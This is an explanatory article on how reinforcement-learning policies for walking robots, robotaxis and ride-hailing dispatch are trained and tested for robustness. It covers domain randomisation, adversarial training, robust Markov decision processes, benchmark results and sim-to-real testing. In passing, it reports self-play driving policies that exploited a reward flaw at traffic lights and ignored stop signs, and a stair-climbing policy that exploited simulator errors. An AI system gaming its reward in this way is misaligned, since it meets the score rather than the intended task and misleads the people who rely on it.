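# Robustness of reinforcement-learning policies in autonomous vehicles, robots and ride-hailing and delivery dispatch

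## What is a learned policy, and what does it mean to call one robust?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step the program receives information about its situation, chooses an action and gets a number, the reward, that scores the immediate result. Over many attempts, usually in simulation, a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. Engineers train policies to balance walking robots and drive cars, and ride-hailing companies use the same mathematics to decide which driver should collect which passenger.

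Loosely speaking, a policy is robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from those it was trained in. A more precise definition needs terms for which conditions differ, how well the policy must work, and how to tell whether it does.

### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next. "Markov" means that, once the present state and action are known, earlier history does not help predict the next state.

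For example, *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a walking policy for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot. Fifty times a second, the policy receives 48 numbers: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the commanded velocity, the angle and speed of each of the twelve joints, and the policy's own previous output. It returns twelve target positions, one per joint, which a fixed formula converts into motor torques. The reward increases when the robot matches the commanded velocity and decreases when its feet slip or land hard. A training attempt ends after 20 seconds, or sooner if the robot falls or runs off the edge of the simulated terrain.

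None of the 48 numbers measures how slippery the floor is. Friction is part of the state because it affects whether the robot slips on its next step, but the policy acts on an observation, which is a partial and sometimes wrong reading of the state.

For a car, the state includes the road, the signals and the position and speed of everything nearby, and the actions are steering and acceleration. A simple reward adds points for reaching the destination and subtracts them for collisions. Training gives the policy no incentive to respect anything the designers leave out of the reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies by self-play, in which a policy practises in traffic driven by copies of itself. Their policies exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

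Driver matching fits the same model, though it looks less like control. *Reinforcement Learning for Ridesharing* (Qin, Zhu and Ye, 2022) describes a common formulation in which the state is a driver's location and the time, the action is to assign the driver to a particular request or leave the driver idle, and the reward is the price of the trip.

Rewards arrive one step at a time, while good decisions often pay off later. The value function deals with this. Under a given policy, the value of a state is the total reward expected from that state onward, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further ahead:

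V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from s.

Splitting off the first reward from the rest gives the Bellman equation, where s′ is the next state:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.9 and a driver could take either a $20 trip to a quiet suburb, where the value of being free for work is $10, or a $14 trip to the city centre, where it is $40. The suburban trip is worth 20 + 0.9 × 10 = $29 and the central one 14 + 0.9 × 40 = $50, so a rule that looks only at the fare picks the worse trip. The values themselves come from experience. Temporal-difference learning, a common method, moves the old estimate a little way towards each new result, with a small step size α:

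V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s)).

### Learning from reward and learning from examples

Imitation learning replaces the reward with demonstrations, so nobody has to write down what good driving is. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record what an expert did in each situation and train a network to reproduce those choices. But competent drivers seldom stray far from the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain little about getting back from the verge, and a cloned policy that drifts there has learned little about how to recover. The developers of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, encountered this problem.

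A reinforcement learner makes its own mistakes in training and so gets practice at recovering from them, provided the simulator responds to its actions. In a closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions affect what happens next, so the surrounding traffic reacts if the simulated car brakes or swerves. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) names reinforcement learning among the techniques that closed-loop simulation makes possible.

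The two methods are often combined. In driving, a good reason to do so is that pure self-play can produce conventions that work among copies of the policy but clash with those of people, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They kept a minimal reward for reaching the goal safely and added 30 minutes of human demonstrations to pull the policy towards human habits. The resulting policies coordinated with recorded human trajectories held back from training, but this doesn't show how people would respond to the policies.

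### A policy inside a system

Deployed products rarely consist of a policy alone. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes a hybrid shipped with version 4.0 of Spot's software. A learned policy handles the part of walking that engineers found hard to program, and a model-based controller handles the rest by predicting the robot's future motion and optimising over it. Miller and colleagues instead let their policy set the joint targets directly. In dispatch, an optimiser usually makes the final assignments. Qin and colleagues describe systems in which learned values become weights in an assignment problem, and a conventional solver then pairs drivers with requests so that no two drivers get the same passenger. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) reports that Lyft's matching algorithm also uses running estimates of drivers' future earnings.

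Robotaxis supplement learned policies with hand-written rules, planners and remote staff whom a car can contact for guidance. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a Critic, a separate component that evaluates the driving and looks for faults. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company argues that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument because some of its competitors use end-to-end systems.

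Because of this machinery, a product can be more or less robust than the learned policy inside it. Uber feeds a learned value function into its matching algorithm as one signal among others. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* explains that the matching system automatically uses the values less if their accuracy drops, so a poor value function need not lead to poor matches. Boston Dynamics acknowledges that its hybrid system largely inherits the limits of the model-based controller, so a learned policy that could cope with some odd terrain doesn't help if the controller underneath cannot. Remote guidance also becomes less useful to a stopped car as the queue for it grows.

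### Where trouble enters

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test suite of more than sixty simulated tasks, identifies the points in the decision process where something can go wrong. The world is in state sₜ, but an error may give the policy a false reading s̃ₜ. The policy chooses an action aₜ from that reading, and a fault may change the action to ãₜ before it reaches the motors. The world then moves to its next state according to transition probabilities P, which may differ from the training simulator's P⁰.

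Observation noise is the gap between the true state sₜ and the observed state s̃ₜ. It leaves the world unchanged but can lead the policy to choose an action that suits the observed state and not the true one. For example, a robot's estimate of its own speed may be wrong, or a phone's location signal may place a driver on the wrong side of a river.

A disturbance is a physical change that alters what an action does, so it appears in ãₜ or in P. For example, a worn motor may deliver less torque than the policy commanded, or ice may let a wheel slide. The policy's usual action can then fail even if the observation is accurate.

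Changes in demand, or in how other drivers and pedestrians behave, are also changes in P (and sometimes in the reward). Formally, a crowd leaving a concert is the same kind of change as a gust of wind, and Gu and colleagues group natural and human variability together. The distinction still matters because people, unlike the wind, react to the policy. Qin and colleagues explain that a fare changes how many people request a trip, completed trips change where drivers end up, and both change the conditions for the next fare. A test that replays past requests misses this feedback, no matter how many requests it includes.

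In the taxi example, suppose a rail strike ends and the true value of a free driver in the centre falls from $40 to $5. The central trip is now worth 14 + 0.9 × 5 = $18.50, well below the suburban one. A policy that still uses the $40 estimate keeps sending drivers to the centre, even though no sensor or car has failed. With a step size of 0.1, one result of $5 lowers the estimate only to $36.50.

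"Distribution shift" means any difference between the conditions in which a policy is trained or tested and those in which it is used. The term is convenient but too broad to diagnose a problem, because protecting a policy against one kind of shift may not protect it against another. Gu and colleagues attribute part of the fragility of existing policies to designs that address only one type of disruption.

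### The parts of a robustness claim

What, then, does the word "robust" assert? Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a definition for machine learning in general. Something is robust only relative to something else: a target (say, how often a robot falls) is robust to a modifier (floor friction) if no change to the modifier within a stated domain moves the target by more than a stated tolerance. In symbols, for target T, modifier M, domain D and tolerance α:

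d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for all m in D,

where d measures distance and "do" means that someone sets M to the value m rather than merely observing it there.

This needs some adapting for deployed policies. The definition measures stability, and a car that ignores stop signs equally often in sunshine and in fog is very stable. A useful claim therefore has to name an acceptable level of the outcome, in addition to any limit on how far it may move. The words "for all m" also set a standard that few real policies can meet, and the definition leaves aside how anyone would establish that the inequality holds. With those gaps filled, a complete claim has five parts:

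- the policy version;
- the perturbation set, meaning the range of changed conditions it covers;
- the outcome measured, with the level that counts as acceptable;
- the strength, which may be every case, a stated probability or an average;
- the evidence or assumptions behind it.

The version matters because these policies keep changing, and evidence about an earlier version is at best indirect evidence about the current one. Boston Dynamics recreates real falls in simulation where it can, adds them to its training or evaluation scenarios and retrains. Uber retrains its value function weekly.

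As for the perturbation set, the Spot policy shows how specific one can be. In training, Miller and colleagues varied the static friction between foot and ground from 0.3 to 1.0, changed the mass of the body by up to 2.5 in either direction (presumably kilograms; the paper omits the unit) and pushed the robot by altering its velocity by up to 0.5 metres per second along each horizontal axis. They also list what they left alone, including joint friction, torque limits and the mass of the limbs. The policy may well cope with a worn joint, but nothing in that list supports saying so. (How training of this kind prepares a policy for the unfamiliar is a subject of its own.)

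Loose robustness claims mislead most when their strength is unclear. J(δ) is the outcome under perturbation δ, where higher is better, and c is the lowest acceptable outcome. An every-case claim requires that J(δ) ≥ c for all δ in the set. A probabilistic claim requires that J(δ) ≥ c with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the acceptable failure rate. An average claim requires only that E[J(δ)] ≥ c. The probability and the average also depend on how often each perturbation occurs, so probabilistic and average claims must include that too.

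The gap between these can be large. If passengers wait three minutes in nine districts and 23 minutes in a tenth, with equal demand in each, the mean wait is five minutes. The average wait is then under six minutes, but the wait in the tenth district is nearly four times that limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises an expectation, so by default it optimises the average.

The test has to suit the strength of the claim. Testing with random perturbations can support a claim about an average or a probability. Gu and colleagues' suite also has a mode in which an adversary searches for the worst perturbation within set limits. Finding one failure this way refutes a claim about every case, but finding none does not prove it.

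The claim "our policy is robust to sensor noise" leaves out the policy's version, the noise level, the outcome, the strength and the evidence. A complete claim might read as follows, again with invented numbers. Version 3.1 of the walking policy keeps the robot upright for 20 seconds in at least 99% of runs on flat ground, at commanded speeds up to 2 metres per second. In these runs, fresh Gaussian noise corrupts every observation at every step, with twice the standard deviation logged during normal walking. The evidence is 10,000 simulated runs from random starting positions, none of them used in training. The claim assumes that the simulator reproduces the robot's motors and footing.

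Stated this way, the claim lets a reader see what it leaves out, such as a sensor that sticks at one value or a steady bias that doesn't average out. The reader can also question the noise model. Miller and colleagues estimated their noise levels from logs of a conservative walking gait, but their policies then ran Spot at over 5.2 metres per second. This assumes that the sensor readings are as clean when the robot runs as when it walks, and a complete claim would state that assumption.

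### What failure costs

How strong a robustness claim must be depends on what happens when the policy fails. A car can injure or kill. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that deadly incidents involving pets prompted Waymo to disclose more about how its system works, and that Waymo stressed to Axios that physical AI has no refresh button. A falling robot can hurt someone nearby, though the consequences Boston Dynamics mentions are damage and the need for an operator to step in.

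In dispatch, a bad decision mainly wastes time and money. A passenger waits longer, a driver earns less, or an order is lost. Qin and colleagues note that requests generally drop out after a much shorter wait than drivers do. These losses are individually small and very frequent, so a platform can often sensibly promise an average level of performance, as long as somebody also checks which districts and drivers fall below it. Companies can also measure the losses by trying a new algorithm on the live market, as Lyft and Uber have done. For a car, a few rare cases cause most of the harm. Average performance over ordinary trips is a poor guide to those cases, and no developer can responsibly wait for fatal crashes on public roads to supply the missing data.

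## How can training prepare a policy for conditions it has not seen?

Developers who cannot wait for rare failures on the street have to create difficult conditions in a simulator and train the policy there. The conditions they create depend on what they think of. A robot trained at friction values of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 has not experienced 0.7, but that value lies between ones it has practised. A cable tangled round its leg is not an intermediate case of this kind, so training helps with it only if it resembles something the robot has practised.

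A hypothetical walking robot has two gaits. The fast gait scores 100 on ordinary floors and 20 on ice, while the careful gait scores 80 on both. Training only on ordinary floors selects the fast gait, and the training results don't show how poorly it performs on ice.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many different simulators. Engineers list the properties that might differ in the real world and give each a range. At the start of a training attempt, the program draws a value for every property, runs the policy in the resulting simulator and uses the rewards to update it. Then it draws new values and starts again. If p is one complete set of values, D the distribution they come from and J(π, p) the expected total reward of policy π in simulator p, the objective is

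max over π of E[J(π, p)], with p drawn from D.

The friction and body-mass ranges that Miller and colleagues used for Spot are an example. How often the program redraws a value matters too. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained its manipulation policy in parallel simulators. Each simulator had its own joint stiffness and damping, which were between 0.3 and 3 times the default and stayed fixed throughout. The program added new noise to the robot's joint readings at every step. Such noise tends to average out over a few steps, whereas an error in joint stiffness persists, so training with one prepares a policy poorly for the other.

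Because the objective is an average, the engineers' choice of D can decide which gait scores higher, even though the real world stays the same. If a tenth of the simulators have icy floors, the fast gait averages 92 and the careful gait 80. If more than a quarter have ice, the careful gait has the higher average, and the robot walks slowly on dry floors as well.

Randomising the simulator more widely during training does not always improve a policy. The robotics text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomising what remains uncertain, since too much variation can reduce precision or make the task needlessly hard to learn. According to the text, randomisation should help when the real system falls within or near the trained variations, but is not guaranteed to help beyond them. *Rethinking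 the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared training without randomisation to training with four widths of randomisation. In tests centred on the unmodified simulator, narrow randomisation often helped, but widening it further could reduce the gain. The best width varied with the task and the learning algorithm.

Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, use a second neural network to set the distribution of training conditions. Its objective combines the policy's reward with a bonus for variety, which pushes it towards the widest range of conditions that the policy can still handle, though these may not match the conditions the policy will meet in use. In six simulated domains and one real one, policies trained this way were more robust than those trained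 on simpler learned distributions.

### Adversarial training

Random sampling mostly produces conditions that the policy already handles. Adversarial training uses an opponent to search for conditions that the policy does not handle. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), an early example, builds on the observation that a modelling error often acts like an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for instance, resembles a push against the direction of motion. An opponent that can apply forces might therefore reproduce the effects of many errors that nobody has listed.

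Their method, RARL, trains two policies. The protagonist controls the robot, and the adversary applies limited forces at chosen points, such as the foot of a one-legged hopping robot. Both observe the state. When the protagonist receives reward r, the adversary receives −r. If μ is the protagonist's policy and ν the adversary's, the problem is

max over μ, min over ν, of E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …].

The algorithm alternates between improving the protagonist for several rounds with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the protagonist fixed. The adversary has to keep learning because otherwise the protagonist could adapt to the behavior of a single opponent.

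The force limit controls how cautious the trained policy is. With a limit of zero, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. As the limit rises, training concentrates on worse outcomes, until the samples are so lopsided that learning becomes unstable. A strong enough adversary can always stop the robot from succeeding, which leaves the protagonist with nothing useful to learn.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. On four simulated tasks, RARL earned a higher mean reward than ordinary training even when nothing disturbed the robot, so robustness seemed not to reduce normal performance. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) later found in *RRLS* that RARL improved worst-case scores but did worse on average than ordinary training in three of five tasks. The two studies used different base algorithms and tests, so their results don't directly contradict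 each other, but an adversary can't be assumed to improve normal performance. Zouitine and colleagues also point out that alternating updates to the policy and its adversary can stall at a pair of policies that does not solve the underlying problem. One remedy is to train against a population of adversaries.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process makes the adversary part of the mathematics. Zouitine and colleagues trace the framework to two papers of 2005, Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. For a policy that always takes the best action in an ordinary process, the Bellman equation becomes

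V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where the sum runs over possible next states s′. The robust version replaces the single model P with an ambiguity set U(s, a), which contains every set of transition probabilities that the designers consider possible:

V(s) = maxₐ min over p in U(s, a) of [R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′)].

For each action the policy could take, an imagined adversary picks the worst probabilities in the set, and the policy takes the action with the best worst-case outcome.

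Suppose action A yields 100 with probability 0.6 and 40 with probability 0.4, for an average of 76, while action B always yields 70. An ordinary policy chooses A. Then suppose an adversary can move up to 0.2 of probability between the outcomes an action can already produce. It can make A yield 100 with probability 0.4 and 40 with probability 0.6, which lowers the average to 64. The robust choice is B, which still yields 70 because it has only one outcome.

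This caution loses 6 if the nominal model was right, because the policy gets 70 instead of 76, and gains 6 if the adversary's model was right. The robust policy's choice depends heavily on the size of the set. Each 0.1 of probability moved lowers the value of A by 6, so the two actions tie when the adversary can move exactly 0.1. If the adversary can move less than that, the robust policy also chooses A and loses nothing through caution.

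An algorithm can solve the robust equation by starting with any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that each sweep shrinks the largest gap between two guesses by at least the factor γ, so all guesses converge to the same answer. With γ at 0.9, 22 sweeps reduce the gap to less than a tenth of its original size. But every sweep includes a minimisation, which *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes as potentially prohibitive in practice. A robot with dozens of continuous readings also has no finite table of states to sweep through. Practical methods therefore approximate the adversary with a trained network, much as RARL does, and lose the guarantee that they have found the worst case.

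### Rectangularity and the price of caution

The robust equation assumes that the adversary picks p separately in each state, so its choice in one state does not limit its choice in another. This property, called rectangularity, lets an algorithm find the worst case one state at a time. For convex sets (those that include every mixture of their members), it allows a solution in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Without rectangularity, the worst choice in one state may depend on the choices in all the others. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, prove that the general non-rectangular problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time.

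Rectangularity is convenient, but it can make a policy guard against conditions that cannot occur. Suppose a delivery drone earns 15 for a round trip, less 10 for each leg flown into a headwind. The wind blows steadily from the east or the west, but the drone does not know which. Either way, it meets a headwind on only one leg and earns 5. A rectangular adversary can choose the wind separately for each leg, so it imposes a headwind on both and the drone loses 5. The robust policy therefore keeps the drone at home, even though any actual trip would earn 5.

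Many uncertainties in robotics stay constant, like a steady wind. A robot's torso, for example, has the same unknown mass in every state, which is why Zouitine and colleagues describe the uncertainty sets in their benchmark as non-rectangular. An algorithm built on the robust Bellman equation may instead optimize for a mass that changes from moment to moment, and so produce a different policy from the one that best handles a fixed unknown mass.

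The adversary in the equation above sees the action before it responds. Under a milder, intermediate assumption called s-rectangularity, it must fix the probabilities for all of a state's actions before the policy draws one. The policy may then do best by choosing at random, as a penalty taker does against a goalkeeper. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) goes further and studies sets that link the probabilities in some states but still allow the problem to be solved state by state. These sets reduce the excess caution in problems that have the right structure.

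### How large a change, and of what kind

Ou and Bi sort ambiguity sets into three families. Parametric sets vary a quantity in the model, such as friction. Moment-based sets limit statistics such as the mean. Discrepancy-based sets contain every distribution within some distance of the nominal one, and the choice of distance measure can reverse the decision.

The example with actions A and B measured only how much probability the adversary moved. The Wasserstein distance also measures how far that probability moves. If each distribution were a heap of earth, the distance would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it is carried. For distributions of where a dispatch company expects requests, moving a tenth of the requests to the next street is a small change, and moving the same tenth across the city is a large one.

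In the example, moving 0.2 of probability from 100 down to 40 takes 0.2 × 60 = 12 units of work. If the adversary can do up to 12 units of work on either action and any yield is possible, it can still lower A to 64, but it can now also lower B from a certain 70 to 58. A then becomes the robust choice. Whether B is safer therefore depends on whether it always yields 70 in reality or only in the nominal model.

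Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its usual form, the adversary cannot use any outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model. If that model leaves out ice, for example, the uncertainty set will not include ice, however large the set is. This measure is therefore a poor choice for guarding against events that are missing from the model altogether.

### Policies that estimate present conditions

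All these methods can leave a robot using one compromise everywhere. A policy that can detect ice could use the careful gait there and the fast gait on ordinary floors. With ice in a tenth of cases, it would average 98, compared with 92 for always using the fast gait and 80 for always using the careful one.

A simulator can supply the true values of properties that the robot cannot measure directly, such as friction and mass. In a common recipe, engineers first randomise these properties and train a policy that receives their true values as extra inputs. They then train an estimator to infer those values, or a compressed summary of them, from the robot's recent observations and actions. For example, if the robot's foot travelled farther than commanded, the floor is probably slippery. On the real robot, the policy uses the estimator's output instead of the true values. *PrivilegedDreamer*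 (2025) calls these hidden values privileged information and builds its method around estimating them, because ordinary domain randomisation tends to produce overly conservative policies when conditions vary widely. According to *PIN-WM* (2025), some legged robots also probe the ground through contact and then adjust their gait, which makes them both fast and robust.

A policy needs time to gather evidence about new conditions before it can adapt to them. A robot may have to slip before it can detect that the floor is icy, and it may fall on that first slip. Different causes can also have similar effects. A weak motor and a heavy load both make a leg accelerate slowly, but they may call for different responses. The estimator was also trained only on the simulated range of conditions, so outside that range its estimates may be wrong even when its confidence is high.

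### What the benchmarks found

Comparisons on common tasks are recent. In Robust Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, on a simulated running robot, adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to its observations or actions. Performance fell quickly as the errors grew, and fell most when the errors appeared only after training. Algorithms designed for robustness also had trouble. For example, OMPO did much worse than under stationary conditions when gravity and wind varied, or when a hopping robot's torso and foot changed length. The robust algorithms had been trained with the disturbances present, so unfamiliar conditions alone do not explain their failures.

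Zouitine and colleagues measured the trade-off between average and worst-case performance. They trained policies for five million steps on five simulated robots and varied three physical properties of each. For a two-legged walker, friction ranged from 0.1 to 4, with a reference value of 0.7. They tested each policy on a regular grid of values for these properties. The scores below are scaled so that ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3, whose adversary chooses the masses and friction, scores 1.

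| Training method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (TD3) | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Adversary applies forces (RARL) | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Adversary alters the robot's actions (NR-MDP) | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Adversary chooses masses and friction (M2TD3) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Domain randomisation was best on average and M2TD3 was best in the worst case, as their objectives would suggest. NR-MDP trained policies against interference with their actions, but on unfamiliar masses and friction they did worse than policies with no robust training. The scores are noisy (the reported spread around the 0.52 is 1.16), so small differences mean little.

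Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the broadest comparison in *RobustRLlib*. Their main experiment covers fourteen robust and six standard algorithms under 220 settings, from locomotion to vehicle control, with five training runs for each algorithm. They froze the policies before testing. On a scale where two fixed reference scores define 0 and 100, the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe, and both groups' scores fell.

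Even that lead came partly from better starting algorithms. Chen and colleagues also compared methods with the algorithms they were built on. Methods that train in deliberately altered simulators gained 6.6 points over their base algorithms, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 9.6. Gains were smaller for offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. One offline group, which trains on predicted futures, led the standard algorithms by 9.8 points but its own base algorithms by only 2.5, with an interval that included zero.

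Robustness to one kind of change sometimes carried over to others, but in ways that could not be predicted from the method's label. In a separate set of 44 settings, SAC with domain randomisation did best under both changed dynamics and delayed actions, although its training had varied physical properties, not delay. ATLA-SA, whose adversary corrupts observations, led under both observation and action errors. Some of its advantage may come from extra training, since it trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for plain PPO. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) found in *RoAd-RL* that some defences that clean up observations just before the policy acts did more damage than the attacks.

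Chen and colleagues found that combined disturbances hurt performance more than any single one. They tested a hopping robot with physical changes, weakened actuation, pushes and delay all at once, and a pushing arm with a different combination. The strongest online and offline robust methods in their tests both fell below half of their undisturbed scores. Passing separate tests for friction, noise and delay therefore does not show that a policy can handle all three together.

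A policy can also earn high reward and still be unsafe. On a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer, PPO with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% performance of SPiDR, a method that also penalises uncertain safety outcomes. But SPiDR stayed within a limit on joint-limit violations in 84% of its attempts, while PPO with domain randomisation never did.

Some evidence of deliberate transfer to unseen conditions comes from a different field, language-model agents that use software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained these agents on disturbed observations, actions and rewards, but not on failures of the tools themselves. The training still closed about 27% of the performance gap on tool failures, though these differ greatly from physical failures.

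### Does enough variety make worst-case training unnecessary?

Domain randomisation is simpler than adversarial training and has worked on real robots. Like large-scale self-play for driving, it relies on the assumption that enough varied experience will cover the conditions that matter. It also has some theoretical support. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studies systems that respond linearly to their controls and have a quadratic cost. It shows that, with a suitable sampling distribution, domain randomisation improves with more data at the best possible rate in the long run. The best known bound for robust control is weaker, and the authors conjecture that this gap is unavoidable because robust control is conservative. However, the result covers errors in estimating a system from data, not conditions that were absent from the data, such as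 an icy floor.

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) objects to using average performance as the objective, arguing that it can be unacceptable where safety or regulation demands good performance in conditions that carry little weight in the average. If one simulator in a thousand has an icy floor, the fast gait averages 99.92. More training makes the estimate of that average more accurate, but the fast gait still has the highest average.

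Suppose a robot recognises ice immediately and scores 100 on ordinary floors and 80 on ice, and no combination of its two gaits does better on either surface. When a single policy can do this well in every condition, maximising its average score also maximises its worst-case score, so in principle training against an adversary adds nothing. That may be why domain randomisation roughly matched M2TD3's worst-case score on one of Zouitine and colleagues' robots, the half-cheetah, which they describe as naturally well balanced. When a robot cannot tell the conditions apart in time, it has to act without knowing which one it faces, and the weights in the average determine which action training favours. Even where one policy could master every condition, rare conditions provide few training examples, so an adversary may still help by finding them sooner.

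*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) suggests combining domain randomisation with an adversarial uncertainty set, so that the simulators need to vary less widely. In its tests on a four-legged robot, policies trained with domain randomisation learned more slowly than those trained with the paper's adversarial method. No benchmark described here establishes what happens at much larger scale. Most of Chen and colleagues' standard tasks used one to five million steps of experience, while their humanoid task used about 147 million.

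Current evidence suggests that training under varied conditions is a sensible default, and that explicit worst-case training is worth the effort when engineers can name a rare condition with severe consequences. Both methods rely on a set of changes that somebody chose. For example, if an adversary can only push on a robot's feet, training against it will never expose the policy to a tangled cable, however long the training lasts.

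## How are robot policies tested against pushes, terrain and worn hardware?

Engineers usually test a robot policy first in simulation, then on the real robot in a laboratory, and finally in places like those where the robot will work. Each step makes the conditions more realistic but allows fewer trials and less control. A simulator can simulate thousands of falls overnight, but each time a real robot falls, someone has to pick it up, check it and sometimes repair it.

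In simulation, engineers keep the policy fixed and vary friction, body mass, motor strength and delay. Small delays can matter. If a policy runs at 50 steps a second and its commands take effect one step late, a robot tipping over at 60° per second tips another 1.2° during that 20-millisecond delay. Engineers can also test the policy in a different simulator from the one it was trained in. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) trained its policy in Isaac Lab and checked it in MuJoCo. This can expose a policy that relies on a quirk of one simulator, though both simulators may leave out the same effects.

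In the laboratory, engineers can push the robot with a known weight and add payloads in known steps, often with a safety line attached. In the field, terrain, weather and lighting vary together, and engineers can't reproduce a stumble exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) recommends using real-world results to correct the simulator and then retraining the policy. The retrained policy needs to go through the earlier tests again.

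### What simulators leave out

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well one policy does in each:

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the expected total discounted reward of policy π. The simulator doesn't have to be exact, because a policy that tolerates the differences can do equally well in both. But a small performance gap is not evidence of robustness by itself, since a policy can be equally bad in both.

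Motors account for much of the reality gap. Most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque instantly, but real motors lag, gears have play between their teeth, and protective electronics limit the current. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) expresses part of the error for a single joint as

Δ(s) = (I_sim s + D_sim) / (I_real s + D_real) − 1,

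where I is the joint's inertia, D its damping, and s a frequency variable that is larger for faster movements. If the real joint has twice the simulated inertia and the same damping, Δ is near 0 for slow movements and approaches −0.5 for fast ones, so the joint moves about half as far as the simulator predicts. A policy could therefore walk well at a steady pace and still respond too weakly to a push.

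Aljalbout and colleagues explain that a robot's available torque falls with battery voltage, which drops under heavy load, so the robot can lose strength during the rapid movements that need it most. Simulators rarely model wear, which changes stiffness and mechanical play over a robot's life, or heat, which alters how motors and sensors perform. Contact is also hard to simulate because real surfaces deform, stick and slip in ways that simulators approximate with points and springs. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), small errors in contact stiffness or friction can destabilise a two-legged robot whose policy otherwise works.

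During training, policies tend to exploit errors in the simulator. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* that stairs modelled as a height map had risers that were not quite vertical. Their policy learned to use the slight slopes, which real stairs don't have, so the researchers rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes.

Failures on hardware can be hard to learn from. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), a policy for Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit failed to walk backwards on the real robot. The paper's method corrects a simulator by matching its sensor readings to real ones, but adding recordings of failures did not solve the problem. Training stops an attempt once the robot is in serious trouble, so the policy has little experience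 of those states and acts erratically in them. As a result, two similar falls can produce very different recordings.

### A quadruped with no recorded falls

Miki and colleagues tested their controller on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They used reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy with privileged information about terrain and friction, then trained a student policy, which ran on the robot, to imitate the teacher from noisy sensor readings. During training, they varied the robot's mass, applied outside forces and occasionally made its feet slippery. In about a tenth of the student's training episodes, the terrain readings were so noisy that they were nearly useless.

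Miki and colleagues tested the robot in the laboratory on wooden steps between 12 and 36.5 centimetres high, with ten trials at each height. It reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 centimetres, and most failures up to that height came from sidestepping the step rather than falling. An earlier controller with no view of the terrain began to fail at 20 centimetres. The researchers also covered the robot's sensors and sent it up and down two stairs. It completed both directions but landed hard on the way down.

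The controller did even better in the field, where Miki and colleagues report no falls in any deployment. The robot completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, though people stopped it to refit a shoe and change batteries. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, four ANYmals covered more than 1,700 metres. This is strong evidence that the controller could handle ordinary rough terrain, but nobody chose the routes to find its weak points.

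### Searching for a fall

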